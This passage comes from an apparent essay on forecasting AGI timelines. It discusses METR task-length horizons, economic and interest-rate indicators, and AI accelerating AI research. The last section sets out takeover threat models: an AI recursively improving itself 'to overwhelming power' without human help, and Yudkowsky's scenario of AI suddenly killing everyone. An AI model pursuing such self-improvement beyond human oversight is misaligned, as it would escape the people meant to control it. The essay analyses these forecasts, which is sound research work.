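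Public models alone give weaker evidence. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi accepts that public models could fit a one-time jump with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but thinks the unreleased models rule this out. Naam replies that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. Both could be right, since a company can first speed up by catching up and then keep going.

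Combining benchmarks into an index reduces the noise from individual tests but doesn't correct for a weakness they share. If nearly all of them use self-contained problems with known answers, the index measures how well AI solves such problems.

### How METR measures task length

METR's time horizon puts tasks of very different kinds on a scale of human working time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. These are some examples:

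| Task | Human working time |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast | 8 hours |

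METR estimated how long tasks take from more than 800 attempts by skilled people, totaling 2,529 hours. For most tasks, it used the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives a very slow attempt less weight than an ordinary average does. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half.) When a task had no usable timings, METR's researchers estimated its length.

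Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. METR fitted a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and β controls how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. It measures how difficult a task the AI can handle, not how long the AI works, since AI usually finishes these tasks several times faster than a person.

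A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. METR first measured GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

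Kwa and colleagues found that the 80 percent horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. If it is five times shorter, β is 0.86, and a model with a 50 percent horizon of one hour succeeds on 80 percent of 12-minute tasks. On the same curve, it succeeds on 95 percent of 2-minute tasks and 99 percent of 17-second tasks.

Time horizons at very high success rates depend heavily on the curve used to relate success to task length. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considers a simpler model in which an agent has a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human. Under this model, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of one hour has an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes and a 99 percent horizon of 52 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99 percent horizon because it would need many more tasks, and a few faulty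 ones could distort the result. Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50 percent is a low bar when reliability is the main problem with generative AI. METR answers that the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown at almost the same rate, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

Horizons rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. The 50 percent horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days, and the 80 percent horizon doubled every 204 days.

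### From one hour to a working year

Suppose the best AI has a horizon of one hour. Reaching a working month of 167 hours would take log₂(167), or 7.4, doublings. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours would take 11.

| Threshold | Doublings | At seven months each | At four months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 7.4 | 4.3 years | 2.5 years |
| One working year | 11.0 | 6.4 years | 3.7 years |

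Two forecasters who agree on the current horizon can therefore make forecasts that differ by almost four years. Raising the threshold from a month to a year adds 2.1 years at the slow rate and 1.2 years at the fast one. Requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent adds about 2.3 more doublings, which take 16 months at the slow rate and 9 months at the fast one.

An error in the starting horizon affects the forecast less than an error in the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues gave the example of o1, an OpenAI model with a horizon of 39 minutes, and calculated that a one-month horizon was 4.8 years away at the past rate of growth. The wait would be 0.6 years longer if o1's true horizon were half as long, and 4.8 years longer if each doubling took twice as long.

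"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" gives mid-2029 as its central estimate for when AI will reach a one-month horizon on software tasks, or around 2027 if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continues. The paper uses one month partly because new employees often start to be useful after about that long. Richard Ngo had also argued that an AI able to outperform most experts given a month for a task could write large applications and make new scientific discoveries.

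### The measurements of 2026

In January 2026, METR expanded its collection to 228 tasks and measured 14 models again. The new tasks barely changed the long-run trend but made recent progress look faster (METR, 2026).

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
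| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Part of the change came from lower estimates for old models and higher estimates for new ones. The estimated horizon of an early version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214 minutes. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so it is no longer measuring exactly the same thing. But the starting year matters more than the choice of tasks. Fitting the trend from 2024 gives less than half the doubling time of fitting it from 2019, although the shorter period contains fewer models.

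The next models reached the limit of the test. METR estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, but the 95 percent interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Timothy Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence of where its ability ended. It was unclear whether the apparent acceleration was real.

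Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) considered her software forecasts much too conservative. In May METR reported a horizon of at least about 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its test tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons.

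Task length would need to double only 3.4 times to grow from 16 hours in May 2026 to a working month. It would reach a working month in the spring of 2028 if it doubles every seven months, in the summer of 2027 if every 131 days, and around March 2027 if every 89 days. All three dates are earlier than the central estimate made in 2025, but they depend on the 16-hour figure, which is at the very edge of what METR could measure.

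METR published an update in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that growth remained exponential for some abilities, but that models were weaker at tasks that need judgment. For instance, they were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for forecasts because progress may have been fastest on the tasks that are easiest to test. Developers train models by rewarding success, which is easiest when a computer can check the answer.

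### Doubts about the human timings

METR's January collection has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR had human timings for only 5 of them and estimated the rest. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also complains that the people METR timed were a very small and biased sample, and concludes that the graph is almost no use for judging how soon AI will replace workers.

Errors in the human completion times seem to affect the level of the trend much more than its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) redid the analysis with uncertainty about human times included. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people moved horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10 percent. At seven months per doubling, a factor of 2.3 shifts a forecast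 by about eight months. The slope could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are.

METR also introduces a bias by estimating task length only from people's successful attempts. People failed more than half the time on many of the longest tasks, and leaving out those failures makes the tasks look shorter. In ErnestScribbler's analysis, counting the failures raises the AI horizons by 28 to 47 percent.

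When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the human participants, they found a 50 percent horizon of only about 1.5 hours, although METR had paid the participants for up to eight hours per task. METR attributes this to its payment scheme, which encouraged people to give up early and move on to easier work. This explanation is plausible, but it means that a forecaster can't read the human level directly off the graph.

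In 2025, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis raised a more basic objection. They called the graph's premise flawed because the time a task takes a person may be a poor measure of its difficulty for AI. AI fails some spatial puzzles that people solve in seconds, while a long calculation may be trivial for a computer. METR replies that on its tasks, human time predicts average AI success quite well. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the time horizons varied widely.

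In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statistician William Fithian (2026) tested how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This probably exaggerated progress while models were crossing that range, from GPT-4 in 2023 to the end of 2024. It can't explain all of the recent speed, because horizons also rose quickly above that range, from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, doubling about every 113 days.

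### Clean tasks

METR's tasks are less messy than most work. They come with full instructions, a computer scores them, nobody else is involved, and a single mistake rarely ruins the result. To see how much this matters, Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or a limited resource. The average was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

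Among tasks of the same length, each extra point of messiness lowered success by about 8 percentage points. If this trend extended to research papers, success would drop by 47 to 96 points, although the trend is unlikely to stay linear that far. METR replies that models improved at about the same rate on the messier half of its tasks as on the cleaner half. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rose by 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025.

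Equally fast progress on the messier tasks is good evidence against a plateau at moderate levels of messiness. If progress is also as fast on much messier work, messiness delays the forecast date without changing the growth rate. But the messiest tasks in the study were still less messy than an ordinary research project, so the results don't establish whether progress on such projects is equally fast.

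### Exponential or faster growth

Kwa and colleagues chose an exponential curve because it fitted their data from 2019 to 2025 very well, while a straight line and a hyperbola fitted badly. They also rejected more flexible curves, which could fit random noise with only 12 leading models in the data.

They nevertheless expect growth to become faster than exponential at some point before AGI. An AI that could do any task human experts can, however long it takes them, would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth can never reach. Growth in the horizon might speed up because AI helps with the research, or because an agent that can notice and correct its own mistakes can keep working almost indefinitely. A shortage of computing power could slow it.

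A small acceleration has a large effect. Suppose that the first doubling from one hour takes seven months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The horizon then reaches a working month after 3.2 years and a working year after 4.0, compared with 4.3 and 6.4 years if the doubling time stays constant. The infinitely many doublings take 7 / 0.1 = 70 months in total, so the horizon becomes infinite after 5.8 years.

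The early part of this curve is hard to distinguish from an exponential. The second doubling takes 6.3 months instead of 7, a difference well within the error of METR's measurements. The shorter doubling times since 2023 are consistent with continuing acceleration, but they also fit a single change to a faster exponential, caused by training models to work as agents. Only continuing acceleration would give a date for an infinite horizon.

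### Tests on real work

Kwa and colleagues also tested AI models on a few real software problems from METR's code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix these problems as the code's maintainers did. AI success rates roughly matched what the contractors' times predicted, but were worse than the maintainers' times predicted. A two-hour horizon may therefore correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's work.

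OpenAI has published much larger figures from its own research work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives these rates of completion without human intervention:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's logistic curve can convert these results into horizons if we assume that every task in a row has a length equal to the geometric mean of that row's two limits, which is about 2.8 hours for one row and 5.7 hours for the other. On that assumption, the 50 percent horizon grew from about 50 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months, while the 80 percent horizon grew only from about 13 to 16 minutes.

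Two points per month is very little data for fitting a curve, and the 80 percent figures lie far outside the range of the data. But Naam, using more of OpenAI's data, also gets an 80 percent horizon of about 16 minutes after adjusting for ambiguous and impossible tasks, and finds that it has grown slowly. If this is right, the agents got much better at hard tasks while still failing at many easy ones. On METR's tasks, the 50 and 80 percent horizons have grown together, so the chosen reliability level affects the length of the horizon but not its growth rate, though on real work it may affect both.

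Naam puts Google's 80 percent horizon on internal work at about nine minutes. He calculates that the task lengths projected from benchmarks are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so it would delay a forecast by only 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam thinks the gap is widening, in which case no fixed delay would correct the forecast. His evidence that it is widening covers only a few months, so it is weaker than his evidence that the gap exists.

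Success on real work also varies by task. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but 25 percent of the time at writing the software that serves models to users, TechRadar reports. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which is part of METR's own work. Its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America.

Completion rates also leave out the effort of checking the work. At OpenAI, work that an agent appeared to have finished could still contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. The time people need to check and repair the work would be a better indicator of when AI can replace them. METR has proposed an indicator based on money, the "expenditure horizon", which The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes as the budget at which a human and an AI achieve the same improvement.

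### Data efficiency and continual learning

Some skeptics think the length of tasks matters less than how AI learns. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that the main obstacle is AI's lack of continual learning, the ability to keep improving on the job. A new employee becomes useful over months of picking up context and correcting mistakes, whereas a model may do better on the first day but retains little of what it learns from feedback after the session ends. Patel gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn on the job as well as people do.

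A related measure is data efficiency, or how much experience a system needs to acquire a skill. Developers trained GPT-3 on 100 human lifetimes' worth of text and later models on far more. By this measure, language models have moved further from the human level while their time horizons were doubling. There are exceptions in narrow areas, such as EfficientZero on Atari games.

Whether poor data efficiency delays AGI depends on where the data come from. If developers can collect or generate enough examples of nearly every task before they release a model, inefficiency only makes training more expensive, which is how Cotra treated it in her forecast. But there aren't enough examples of a company's unwritten habits or the history of its code, so an AI has to learn them from a few, as a new employee does.

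Time horizons on METR's tasks could keep growing for some time without any progress in continual learning, because most of the tasks require little context by design. METR's test on its own code fits this concern, since the models knew the tools but struggled with the wider context, whereas the contractors often didn't know the tools.

It is harder to see how the trend in task length could continue up to tasks that take a real working month. A person learns a great deal during a month-long project, and an AI would need some way to do the same. Long written notes and larger working memories might be enough. People who trust the trend tend to assume they will be, but Scott Alexander is less sure.

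Forecasters can't extrapolate a date for continual learning because they have no long series of measurements for it like METR's for task length. They have to guess when somebody will solve the problem, or whether anyone needs to. A useful test would give an AI and a new employee the same job for six weeks and count the corrections each needs. If the employee's corrections halve while the AI's stay the same, a longer time horizon on self-contained tasks won't have enabled the AI to learn on the job as the employee does.

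## Economic output, investment and market prices as indicators

Benchmarks and time horizons measure what AI can do on chosen tasks. Economic data cover everything people pay for, so nobody has to choose the tasks, but the data may change too late to help a forecaster. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed in 2021 about how late that change would come.

### The output-doubling test

In his 2018 essay, Christiano defined a slow takeoff in terms of world output. He predicted that output would double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. He still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

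Output that doubles in n years grows by 2^(1/n) − 1 a year.

| Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 20 years | 3.5% |

In 2021, Christiano put world economic growth at 3 to 4 percent a year. Growth is still far closer to that range than to 19 percent, the annual rate that would double output in about four years. But a four-year doubling can begin with years of ordinary growth if growth in the later years is fast enough to compensate.

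A takeoff can therefore pass the test and still feel abrupt, as *A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out. Suppose AI can replace human workers perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output, and suppose AI output triples every year. In the table below, human output starts at 100 and grows by 3 percent a year, and AI output catches up with it in year 4.

| Year | Human output | AI output | Total | Growth |
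|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | 101 | – |
| 1 | 103 | 4 | 107 | 6% |
| 2 | 106 | 13 | 119 | 11% |
| 3 | 109 | 38 | 147 | 24% |
| 4 | 113 | 113 | 225 | 53% |
| 5 | 116 | 338 | 454 | 102% |

Output more than doubles in the first four years and then doubles again in the fifth, so Christiano's prediction holds. But AI produces only about 1 percent of output at the start, and someone who dismissed any growth below 20 percent as an ordinary boom would notice the takeoff only a year before the one-year doubling began.

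AI Impacts checked whether economic output has ever doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. This probably happened between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, but estimates of output that far back are too sparse to show much.

### Why output might stay on trend

Yudkowsky expected world output to keep growing at around 5 percent a year, with no four-year doubling, until AI suddenly killed everyone. In his discussion with Christiano and colleagues, he called world output one of the smoothest measures he knew. It adds up a vast number of products, most of which go through several stages of production. If AI speeds up one stage, the next soon becomes the bottleneck.

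The same thing happens across products. If half of what the world buys became ten times cheaper to produce and the other half didn't change, the whole basket would cost 55 percent as much, so people could afford 1.8 times as much of it. If the first half became ten thousand times cheaper, they could afford about twice as much. An enormous further advance in AI would hardly affect measured output until it also made the other half cheaper to produce.

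Yudkowsky also thought that governments would keep AI out of much of the economy. Perfect machine translation wouldn't let people work in countries that won't admit them. Imperfect self-driving cars might work well in new cities with no other traffic, but nobody is allowed to build such cities. He thought a world with open borders and no limits on housing or medical supply might well double its output before AGI, although perhaps not in four years. In his debate with Christiano, he argued that in the actual world a slightly better product often earns nothing, and only something clever enough to get around the rules makes money. His example was Bitcoin, which succeeded after governments had shut down an earlier digital currency, e-gold.

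Christiano answered that housing and healthcare wouldn't matter much at the start of explosive growth, because they are slow to change and have little effect on other industries. He listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines as things AI could improve. Some countries might refuse to build them, but he thought it unlikely that every country would. Cotra made a similar argument about lightly regulated industries. On either argument, an economy could grow very fast while most people's homes and hospitals stayed the same.

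Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He imagined a case in which world output rose by only 10 percent, but did so because the production of computing capacity, previously 2.5 percent of output, had quadrupled. He said that would start to look like part of a runaway process. The growth of the computing industry is therefore a better test of their disagreement than total output.

Christiano and Yudkowsky also considered a bet on whether world output would grow by 10 percent in some year before any catastrophe. Christiano thought this very likely. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, but said that growth clearly caused by AI would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario. They put off writing down terms because Yudkowsky could win only once the world was ending, while Christiano could win in any ordinary year of fast growth.

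### What the economy shows in late 2026

Capital spending is a leading indicator, because companies build data centers for the demand they expect. AI companies' revenue shows what customers are currently willing to pay for. Productivity, wages and total output lag, because they change only after many employers have reorganized their work.

Investment has risen fastest. Wachter and Wachter's slides, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), show annual capital spending by five large American technology companies rising from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026, or by nearly 50 percent a year. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), by the economist Jason Furman, puts all US spending on data centers and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes a forecast that the buildout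 will average 3.63 percent of GDP from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railroads took.

This favors Christiano, who expected investment to rise rapidly as AI became more useful. Yudkowsky had said that this would require AI to earn huge profits that regulators didn't block, which he considered possible but not likely. Rising memory chip prices, which the New York Fed (2026) links to demand from AI, also fit Christiano's expectation that a boom would bid up the cost of its inputs. Yudkowsky can still argue that the decisive system will come from somewhere investors aren't putting their money.

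But the boom is narrower than Christiano's list of industries. The San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* finds that companies positive about AI account for all the growth in capital investment by US public companies since early 2024, while investment by the rest fell slightly. Furman reports that spending on factory construction, adjusted for costs, fell 22 percent over the past year. Some of the factories that supply the boom are abroad, so American construction figures can't rule out the wider growth Christiano described, but they do show that it hasn't begun across American industry.

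Revenue also somewhat favors Christiano's view, because AI is earning a lot before it can do everything, as he expected. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that the companies that make AI models have grown extremely fast and now produce a noticeable share of the software industry's output. But Yudkowsky had said that a coding assistant might make a lot of money, since software is lightly regulated. He also warned that revenue can understate the value of AI, because competition forces companies to pass much of that value on to customers.

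Productivity data are harder to interpret. Carollo and colleagues think AI's effect on productivity has been small so far, and that the recent rise in US productivity growth mostly began before generative AI spread. Furman sees signs of a gain but calls them "debatable and not large". Finance chiefs surveyed for the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix* credited AI with raising labor productivity at their companies by an average of 1.8 percent in 2025 and expected an average of 3.0 percent in 2026. A 1.8 percent gain across the whole economy would be about as large as normal annual US productivity growth, so it should be visible in the national figures. The executives may be crediting AI with gains that would have happened anyway.

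A common explanation for weak productivity figures is the J-curve. When companies adopt a new technology, they spend time on training and reorganization, which statisticians mostly don't count as output. Measured productivity therefore dips or stalls before it rises. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the view that the US is already entering the rising part. The theory is plausible, but productivity would also be low if AI were a disappointment, so low productivity is poor evidence for either explanation.

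Effects on the labor market are small and mixed, although Carollo and colleagues cite evidence that AI is affecting early-career workers and some narrow occupations. This pattern would be expected if adoption is slow, but it is also consistent with Yudkowsky's view.

The effect on output is also small. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to compare the actual economy with one in which data-center spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, spending exceeded that trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. About 1 percentage point of this went to imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. The extra spending had raised GDP by about 0.3 percent, or 0.6 percent including the effect of the stock market boom. These figures exclude any productivity gains from using AI.

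Christiano's test uses world output, to which the imported chips contribute. The US produces roughly a quarter of that output, so extra spending worth 1.3 percent of US GDP is about a third of a percent of the world's. That is the total after more than two years of the boom, whereas doubling output in four years requires 19 percent growth every year. Such a doubling would have to come mostly from the work AI does, because data-center construction is far too small.

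Normal growth so far is consistent with Christiano's view, but it limits the dates he can consistently give for a one-year doubling of output. His view implies that output can double during 2030 alone only if it has already doubled over some four-year period ending by the close of 2029. If output grows by 3 percent in 2026, it would then have to grow by about 25 percent a year from 2027 through 2029 to meet that condition. A forecaster who finds this absurd has to expect a later takeoff or a less gradual one.

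Most of these readings fit both views because both men would forecast the next few years by extending current trends. In a comment on the debate, Yudkowsky described his own story as business as usual until the world starts to end sharply, and Christiano's as smooth growth that ends the world smoothly. The investment boom is the only reading that one of them clearly expected more than the other did.

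### Share prices and interest rates

Market prices might give earlier warning than output, since investors care about the distant future. Furman calculates that seven companies involved in the AI buildout account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of US public companies since ChatGPT came out. Their combined value has more than tripled, while the rest of the market has risen by about half.

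High prices for AI shares may reflect expectations of a profitable new industry rather than of transformative AI. Investors could also be buying the shares as insurance. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), which AI agents wrote except for the preface, presents a model in which people pay extra for AI shares because those shares would do well if AI took away their other income. High prices would then partly reflect fear of that loss. Share prices can't reveal fears of extinction, because no investor would survive to receive a payout.

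Interest rates don't have that last problem. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if people expect either explosive growth or extinction. People who expect to be far richer soon have little reason to save, and neither do people who expect to be dead. With fewer people willing to lend, borrowers have to pay more. The standard formula is:

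r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is expected growth. ρ measures how much people discount the future, partly because they might die before it arrives, and σ measures how strongly they prefer to keep their spending even over time. In an earlier post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish set ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1. With those values, if everyone knew that growth would rise from 2 to 30 percent a year, the real interest rate would rise from 3 to 31 percent.

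Actual rates were far below that. At the end of 2022, the 30-year real rate in the US was 1.6 percent, and no rate in their data had ever exceeded 5 percent. They concluded that either transformative AI is probably more than 30 years away or investors are making an enormous mistake. Unlike the output test, this argument doesn't depend on how gradual takeoff will be, because long-term rates should rise in advance even if output stays normal until transformative AI arrives.

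Their main evidence for the link with growth is that higher rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years in the US and Britain, and over the next 10 years in Australia and Canada. They acknowledge that the periods overlap and the countries' economies move together, so there are far fewer independent observations than points on the graph. For the link with mortality, they rely on studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more and invested more in education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but neither study measured an interest rate.

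The jump to 31 percent also depends on certainty. If a bond matures in T years and its owner has a probability p of being dead by then, or so rich that the payment hardly matters, the bond is worth about 1 − p times what it otherwise would be. Its yearly yield then rises by roughly −ln(1 − p) / T.

| Probability before the bond matures | Added to the 10-year rate | Added to the 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
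| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 16 points | 5.4 points |

If the rest of the argument is right, low rates are therefore strong evidence that investors don't think transformation within ten years is likely. They are weak evidence against a 20 percent chance within 30 years, because other influences on rates, such as an aging population, could easily hide the 0.7 points that this chance would add.

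### Objections to the interest-rate argument

Investors may be slow to anticipate AI. In September 2021, Yudkowsky pointed out that markets were falling sharply over the Chinese property developer Evergrande, whose troubles he had read about several weeks earlier. He saw no reason to trust traders to anticipate AI if they react late to a company's debts. Chow and colleagues regard efficient markets as a reasonable starting assumption and note that anyone who disagrees can bet on rising rates. But that bet is useful only if other investors change their minds while money still matters. Someone who doesn't expect that to happen in time would do better to spend their savings, and one person's spending is too small to move the bond market.

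Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" can take different forms. For example, someone who expects AI to produce expensive life-extending treatments might save more to afford them.

Growth may also be unequal. Chow and colleagues reply that rich investors have the most influence on prices, and that those who expected to get much richer would stop lending. Later economic models give conflicting results. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that each household's share of AI labor will depend on its wealth when transformative AI arrives, and finds that this raises interest rates substantially beforehand. In a newer model of his, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), the safe interest rate falls to near zero while growth rises from 2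 to 11 percent. If that model is right, today's rates provide little information about when transformative AI will arrive.

Wachter and Wachter start from AI companies' capital spending and ask how much growth would justify it, since the companies risk bankruptcy if profits don't follow. In their model, the spending makes sense if a boom multiplies productivity in the AI sector by about 2.7. They then allow a 50 percent chance of another such boom in each of two years, 2028 and 2029. In the model, this adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030. The safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point, because faster expected growth comes with much more risk, which increases demand for safe bonds. Even 58 points on top of normal growth would fall short of a doubling of GDP in four years. The calculation also assumes that the companies have judged their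 investments well, which railroad investors often failed to do.

### How bond yields react to new models

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) tested how investors reacted to AI releases by looking at US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On the simplest version of the interest-rate argument, impressive releases should have pushed long-term yields up. Instead, yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later.

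Yields fell mostly around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their date for general AI earlier, and barely changed around the other 13. Andrews and Farboodi compared these movements with those around randomly chosen dates in the same years. After correcting for the number of maturities they tested, they found that a fall as large as the one around the 17 releases would occur by chance about 4 percent of the time over the full window, and less than 1 percent over a window half as long. A different test gave 12 percent for the full window, which is too high to rule out luck. Dropping any three dates didn't change the direction of the result, but sometimes made it statistically insignificant.

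Investors are probably reacting to AI, but it's hard to say what they believe. Under the standard model, the average AI release lowered either expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. If the whole effect were on growth, 30 releases would have lowered expectations by about 1.5 points, which is most of normal growth. It would be strange for good news about AI to make investors that pessimistic. Andrews and Farboodi mention other possible explanations. The gains may go to wealthy people who save a lot, or faster growth may make government debt safer. Either would lower bond yields without anyone expecting slower growth.

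Market reactions also seem to depend on the type of release. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. An average over all releases can therefore hide reactions in opposite directions.

A large rise in interest rates would also be ambiguous. *Artificial intelligence structural shifts and monetary policy* (Brainard, 2025) argues that AI companies' demand for capital is raising the cost of financing for everyone else. Rates could rise because companies are borrowing to build data centers, even if most lenders expect only an ordinary technology boom.

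## AI speeding up AI research as the decisive indicator

AI companies can use their own systems right away, so AI may speed up its own development long before it has much effect on output or interest rates. Many forecasters now watch this speed-up more closely than any other indicator. Faster research shortens the time needed to reach a given threshold, whereas a higher test score shows only that AI is closer to it. If AGI is six years away at the current pace, doubling the pace cuts the wait to three years, or less if the better AI then speeds up research again. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) mentions economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

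### Christiano's crossover point

On September 21, 2021, Christiano described to Yudkowsky and Cotra how AI might take over its own development. In the simplest version, people and AI do the same kind of research and their contributions add up. While people do most of the work, AI output doubles about once a year. The crossover point comes when AI contributes as much to further progress as human researchers do. After that, each doubling also doubles the research effort, so the next one takes half as long:

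6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

Each later doubling takes half of the time left in the year, so they all fit into 12 months. After ten of them, AI output is about 1,000 times as high and about nine hours of the year remain. Actual growth would hit some limit before the year ended, as it would on Roodman's curve for the world economy.

Christiano considered this close to the most extreme plausible fast takeoff. He thought people and AI were more likely to complement each other, in which case a mixed team would outperform AI alone and progress would speed up before the crossover. He also expected the industries that make AI hardware and software to account for 10 to 20 percent of world output by then.

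He suggested asking how long an AI would take to improve itself to overwhelming power with no human help. He expected that time to fall smoothly, perhaps by half each year. At that rate, an AI that needs two hours would come 13 years after one that needs two years, so the slower one would have finished long before. Yudkowsky agreed that the two-year system would come first, but not that it would come more than two years earlier.

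Cotra thought Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how long self-improvement would take when it first becomes possible. Everyone agreed that GPT-3 couldn't improve itself however long it ran, so the time it would need was infinite. In her summary, Yudkowsky expected this time to drop from infinity to something short, while Christiano expected it to drop to something long and then keep falling.

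### The chain-reaction argument

Yudkowsky compares self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, whose growth depends on the multiplication factor k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If a pile starts with a million fissions per generation, then after 10,000 generations it has 45 per generation with k = 0.999 and 22 billion with k = 1.001. Although the two piles are almost identical, the reaction dies out in the first and grows in the second until something stops it.

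For AI, k would be the number of further improvements that an average improvement leads to without human help. If k is below 1, a single improvement leads to this many in total, including itself:

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

This is 2 improvements at k = 0.5, 10 at 0.9 and 1,000 at 0.999, with no limit above 1. A modest change to an AI's design could therefore turn a useful research assistant into a system that no longer needs researchers.

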